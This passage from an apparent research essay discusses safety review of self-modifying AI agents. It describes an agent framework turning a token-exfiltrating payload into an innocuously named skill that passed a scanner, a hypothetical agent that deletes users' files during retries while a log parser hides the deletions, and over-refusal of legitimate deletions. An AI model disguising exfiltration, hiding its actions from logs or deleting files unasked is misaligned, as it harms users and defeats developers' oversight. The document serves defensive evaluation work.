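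Lin and colleagues give another reason not to rely on an automatic scan. In their tests with 40 attack payloads, the agent framework Hermes turned the malicious material into new skills. A security scanner was active on one installation route, but it blocked only one payload and partly detected three more. (The paper's conclusion gives a different figure, five of eight, without explanation.) In one case, the payload openly sent a login token to an outside address. Hermes rewrote it as a skill with a function called `remote_validate_token`, which sounds like a routine check, and the scanner let it through.

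A second framework, OpenClaw, queued all 40 payloads for the user's approval, which Lin and colleagues count as a 100% block rate. The changes waited for a decision, but the experiment didn't measure what people would have decided. Someone who receives dozens of such requests a day may approve them without reading them.

A developer can limit the number of approval requests by requiring human approval only for certain edits. Fu and colleagues list changes to permissions, network access, credentials, deployment and human-review requirements. That list covers the retry loop and the deleted line, but doesn't clearly cover the log parser. Since the log parser can hide the effects of the other two, it would be sensible to add logging and evaluation code to the list.

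The reviewer also has to read the parts together. Suppose a step fails because a file with the same name already exists. The retry loop lets the agent delete that file and try again, no instruction requires it to ask first, and the parser leaves the deletion out of the summary.

### Choosing the tests

Zhou's test framework for regulated software starts from six kinds of risk and assigns tests to each. For example, questions with known answers test for factual errors, and attempts to extract protected data test for privacy risks. Zhou warns that a single incident can involve several kinds of risk. The framework draws on earlier literature and on experience with an assistant for clinical research software. It has not been compared with other ways of choosing tests, so this step is a proposal.

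Applied to the invented edit, the same approach might give the following tests:

| Part of the edit | What it could affect | Added tests |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loop with shell access | Damage after a failed step, access to protected data, obedience to planted instructions | Tasks whose first attempt must fail; folders that contain secrets; files with planted commands |
| Deleted confirmation line | Loss of files that the user wants | Requests to free space, rename files or merge folders |
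| Log parser | Developers' ability to notice harm | Runs with a known bad action, to see whether it appears in the summary |

These extra tests come on top of a fixed core that runs for every edit and covers harmful requests, planted instructions, destructive actions, leaks, and harmless requests that look dangerous. The case for a fixed core is stronger than that for any particular choice of extra tests. AFlow's search removed most refusals by adding a step that chose among answers, though the edit contained nothing about safety.

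A test also has to be able to detect the fault it is meant for. The evidence on this comes from ordinary programming. In *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrote a test from the description of a bug, without seeing any attempted repair. The test had to fail on the buggy code before the system froze it. A second agent could then revise its repair up to five times in response to the test.

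The share of problems solved was 61.2% without tests, 57.3% with tests written by the model Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, and 65.3% with tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Requiring only that a test fail on the buggy code was too weak, since only 22.2% of Qwen's attempts produced a test that failed on that code and passed on the correct repair.

Safety tests may well have the same weakness. A reviewer can try the deletion test on an unsafe version that deletes without asking and on a safe version whose control code blocks every unrequested deletion. Unless the test fails the unsafe version and passes the safe one, it needs rewriting before anyone uses it to judge the child.

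### Comparing three versions

The reviewer runs the original agent, the parent and the child on the same new cases. The numbers below are invented counts of bad outcomes.

| Test | Original | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a file the user wanted (200 cases) | 6 | 8 | 31 |
| Obeys a planted instruction (200 cases) | 22 | 10 | 13 |
| Carries out a harmful request (100 cases) | 9 | 9 | 10 |
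| Refuses or needlessly questions a legitimate deletion (100 cases) | 12 | 11 | 2 |

On the deletion test, the child newly fails 26 cases and newly passes 3. If the edit had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about twice in 100,000 comparisons. The reviewer reads the 26 new failures and finds that 19 happened during a retry.

To find out which part is responsible, Zhou and colleagues suggest building hybrids of the old and new components. The parent makes 8 bad deletions. Adding only the retry loop raises that to 14, and removing only the line from the prompt raises it to 12. Making both changes raises it to 31, an increase of 23, although the separate increases sum to only 10. Reviewing each change separately would have missed the larger problem they cause together.

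Zhou and colleagues also recommend giving the unchanged parent agent the same tools, budget and chances to repair its work as the child. The child's extra attempts could explain its five-point gain. If the parent does as well when allowed to retry with its old tools, the company doesn't need the shell.

Planted instructions call for a different judgement because each one the child obeys can now do more harm. The child obeys three more than the parent, a difference that could easily be chance, and it does better than the original. But an instruction that could once only misuse a file tool can now make the agent run any command.

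Fresh test cases should vary how the agent could cause the harm as well as the wording. An agent with shell access can destroy a file by overwriting it, moving it to a folder that the system empties every night, or writing a script that deletes it later. A test that only counts calls to the delete tool would miss all of these. The hardcoded guesses in *Harmony Harness* and the name-dependent protections in *EvoSafeHarness* are good evidence for this step.

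### Over-caution and dangerous skills

The last row of the table shows the drawback of the confirmation line. The parent refused or needlessly questioned 11 of 100 legitimate deletions, while the child did so for only 2. The over-refusal test matters even more when developers try to repair the child. Suppose they add a rule to the control code that makes the agent ask before every deletion. Bad deletions almost disappear, but the agent now needlessly questions 41 legitimate ones. A narrower rule, which makes the agent ask only if the user has not named the file and the agent did not create it, reduces that to 9. If the tests included no harmless requests, the first rule would look at least as good as the second.

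Hazardous capabilities need to be measured again if the agent has become more able, as the gains in *CyberEvolver* suggest. When to do this is a matter of judgement. One reasonable rule is to count the total gain since the last version that was tested for these capabilities, so that ten small improvements add up. Another is to repeat the test whenever an edit gives the agent a new means of action. The uncertain five-point gain on file tasks is weak evidence of hacking skill, but a shell with repeated attempts is useful for hacking. The company should therefore give the parent and the child the same small set of hacking tasks in an isolated network, and order a full evaluation if the child does clearly better.

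### Accepting, rejecting and undoing

The reviewer rejects this child but keeps the part that might be useful. The developers limit the retry loop to a temporary copy of the project folder, put the narrower confirmation rule in code that the search can't edit, and restore the old parser. The resulting child has to go through the tests again, because no one has measured this combination.

If the change passes, the company can release it to 1% of sessions first. Fu and colleagues recommend a limited release and a way to undo the change, but they don't report testing whether either protects against safety regressions. A limited release reduces the number of people a fault can harm, but it can easily miss rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions has about an 82% chance of not appearing in 2,000 sessions.

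Fu and colleagues also want each accepted change to include a record of the checks that ran, what they left untested and which risks remain. For the repaired agent, the record might list folders shared by two companies as untested. The next reviewer can then start with those folders when an edit affects sharing.

Undoing the change takes more than restoring the old code, because the agent may have saved notes or skills while the faulty version was running. Zhou and colleagues describe a case called EVOMAL in which an agent copied a malicious skill into new skills, and the copies survived the removal of the original. The company should therefore keep a complete snapshot from before the release, including the agent's memory, and practice restoring it. It also needs backups of the project folders, because restoring the old code doesn't recover deleted files.

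### Testing the review with planted faults

A review that has approved 50 changes in a row may be working well or may be missing every fault. Developers can find out which by planting known faults. They take 40 harmless edits and add one fault to each. For each faulty edit, they also make a harmless one with similar-looking code, as in the tests of model auditors. Reviewers receive all 80 mixed in with their ordinary work, without knowing which changes are planted.

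The planted faults should include kinds that search runs and products have already produced, such as a missing log marker, a skipped certificate check and an old instruction that returns. Some should not be visible in the code, as with AFlow's selection step, so that only tests of behaviour can find them. The developers record which step caught each fault and make sure that no version with a planted fault can reach users.

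Suppose the review catches 34 of the 40 faults, or 85%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 94%. Even if the review caught all 40, its true miss rate could be as high as 7%. The harmless twins are needed too, because a reviewer can catch every fault by rejecting everything. Tao and colleagues account for this when training their test writer. They average the share of correct repairs that a test accepts and the share of incorrect ones that it rejects, so a test that rejects everything scores 50%.

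Lin and colleagues in effect ran such a check on the Hermes scanner, which caught one fault in 40. Few developers publish a comparable figure for their own reviews.

Planted faults only test whether a reviewer catches the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant. For real edits, two reviewers can work separately and compare their lists. If one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is $12 \times 10 / 8 = 15$, of which they have found 14. The estimate assumes that the reviewers miss faults independently. Two copies of the same model tend to miss the same faults, which makes the estimate too low.

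### Which checks to run when

Running the whole procedure on every child would be wasteful, since most children in a search lead nowhere. The checks can come in three tiers:

| Stage | Checks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Every child | Protected files are intact; a model auditor reads the diff; about 30 core safety cases run | Recorded tampering and auditor tests support the first two; the small core is a proposal |
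| Before a child becomes a parent | A person reads the diff; the origin of any new feedback is clear; core and edit-specific cases run on the child, its parent and the original | Poisoning and before-and-after experiments support the comparison; the choice of extra tests is a proposal |
| Before release | Larger sets of fresh cases, over-refusal tests, hazardous-capability tests where needed, then a limited release with a rehearsed return | Experiments support the tests; the trigger for capability tests and the limited release are proposals |

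Suppose a search produces 80 children, of which 20 become parents and 2 are candidates for release. Every child runs 30 core cases. The 20 future parents need 100 cases on three versions, or 300 runs each, and the 2 candidates need 1,000 cases on three versions, or 3,000 runs each. The total is

$$80 \times 30 + 20 \times 300 + 2 \times 3000 = 14{,}400 \text{ runs.}$$

Giving every child the release tests would take 240,000 runs. At two minutes per run, the tiered plan takes 20 days of computing time, or 12 hours with 40 runs in parallel.

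The small first tier misses many faults. If 5 of its 30 cases concern deletion, the hypothetical child agent would pass all five about 43% of the time, despite its high rate of bad deletions. Keeping faults out of the lineage therefore depends mainly on the second tier.

Running the second tier is worth the extra work over testing only the finished agent, because agents inherit faults from their ancestors. If 3% of accepted edits carry a serious fault and the final agent inherits 20 accepted edits, about 46% of final agents would contain at least one serious fault. If a check before each child becomes a parent catches 80% of the faults, the figure falls to about 11%.

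In a lineage of 16 edits, a reviewer can find a single lasting fault in four steps by testing the version halfway along, then repeatedly halving the stretch that remains. Removing the fault is harder once later edits depend on it, as Shang and colleagues found with harmful skills. The final review is still necessary because edits that were harmless when they entered the lineage can interact.

### Safety as a goal or as a limit

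The published proposals disagree about how the search should handle safety. Fu and colleagues use it both as a possible gain and as a constraint. Their search promotes changes that improve reliability, cost or safety without losing cases already solved, but elsewhere they treat safety as a set of properties that no edit may break.

Zhou and colleagues mainly ask whether an agent has improved. They want evaluations to report separate rates for the cases an update gains and the cases it loses, and to include security when it is part of the intended result. Few of the 108 methods they counted seem to do this. Only 21 used any measure of software quality beyond correctness, a category that covers speed and memory use as well as security, and only 5 used human judgements.

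Lin and colleagues want fixed limits outside the search. Their account of selection could equally support including safety in the score, since selection gradually weakens whatever the score omits. But they also worry that an agent that only looks safe during testing could outscore one that gives up performance to be safe, so a safety score might select for deception. The evidence they cite comes from training a model's weights. In scaffold search, the closest case is the perfect security score in *Harmony Harness*, which came from fitting the tests and required no deception.

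The invented child shows what is at stake. It gains 5 points on tasks and makes bad deletions in 11.5% more of the cases. If the search maximises

$$T - \lambda A,$$

where $T$ is the task score and $A$ the rate of bad deletions, it prefers the child whenever $\lambda$ is below about 0.43. Somebody has to choose that number. A fixed limit rules out trading safety for task gains. But it gives the search no reason to reduce the parent's 8 bad deletions, and if it leaves a margin, the search can use the margin up.

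Treating safety as both a goal and a limit seems best. The score includes some attacks, so that the search looks for better defences, and a child must also pass a separate set of hidden tests to continue. Permissions are not part of this trade-off. The success of HARDE and EvoSafeHarness supports including attacks in the score, but I know of no trial that has run the same search with safety as a goal, as a limit and as both.

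The proposals also differ on human approval. Lin and colleagues define a self-evolving agent as one that changes itself without human approval at each step. Read strictly, that definition excludes an agent that queues every change for approval, although such a queue was the only defence in their experiment that held all the attacks. Zhou and colleagues' definition allows human approval, which fits the products they describe. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, drafts new memories and skills and holds them for review.

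### Would testing bring the search to a halt?

Developers can reasonably object that a search depends on quick, cheap trials, and that testing after every change would stop it. The concern about computing time is the weaker part of this objection. Zhou and colleagues divide the cost of producing an update by the number of times people use it, and developers can do the same with the cost of a review. A $5,000 review adds five cents to each job if the agent does 100,000 jobs, but $100 if it does 50.

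False alarms are a more serious problem. If an edit must pass five independent checks and each wrongly rejects 5% of good edits, the search loses 23% of them. A failed check in the early tiers should therefore lead to more tests before anyone rejects the child. Meanwhile, the search can continue from other parents, as long as everything stays in the sandbox.

Reviewers' time is also limited. Reading 20 diffs for half an hour each takes ten hours, which is manageable if the search runs for two weeks but not if it finishes overnight. Zhou and colleagues suggest adopting small, reversible changes early and asking for broader evidence before changing the agent's architecture. A company could let its agent save notes about folder names after automatic checks alone, but require a person to review any change that adds a shell or a new confirmation rule.

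Reviewing every change is hardest to justify for an agent that rewrites itself every hour for a single user. Each version does only a few jobs before it is replaced, and nobody will read 24 diffs a day. Such an agent can still edit itself freely if its permissions are narrow and it works on copies of the user's files. If the user wants to give it shell access and let it delete the originals, it has to edit itself less often so that each change can be reviewed.
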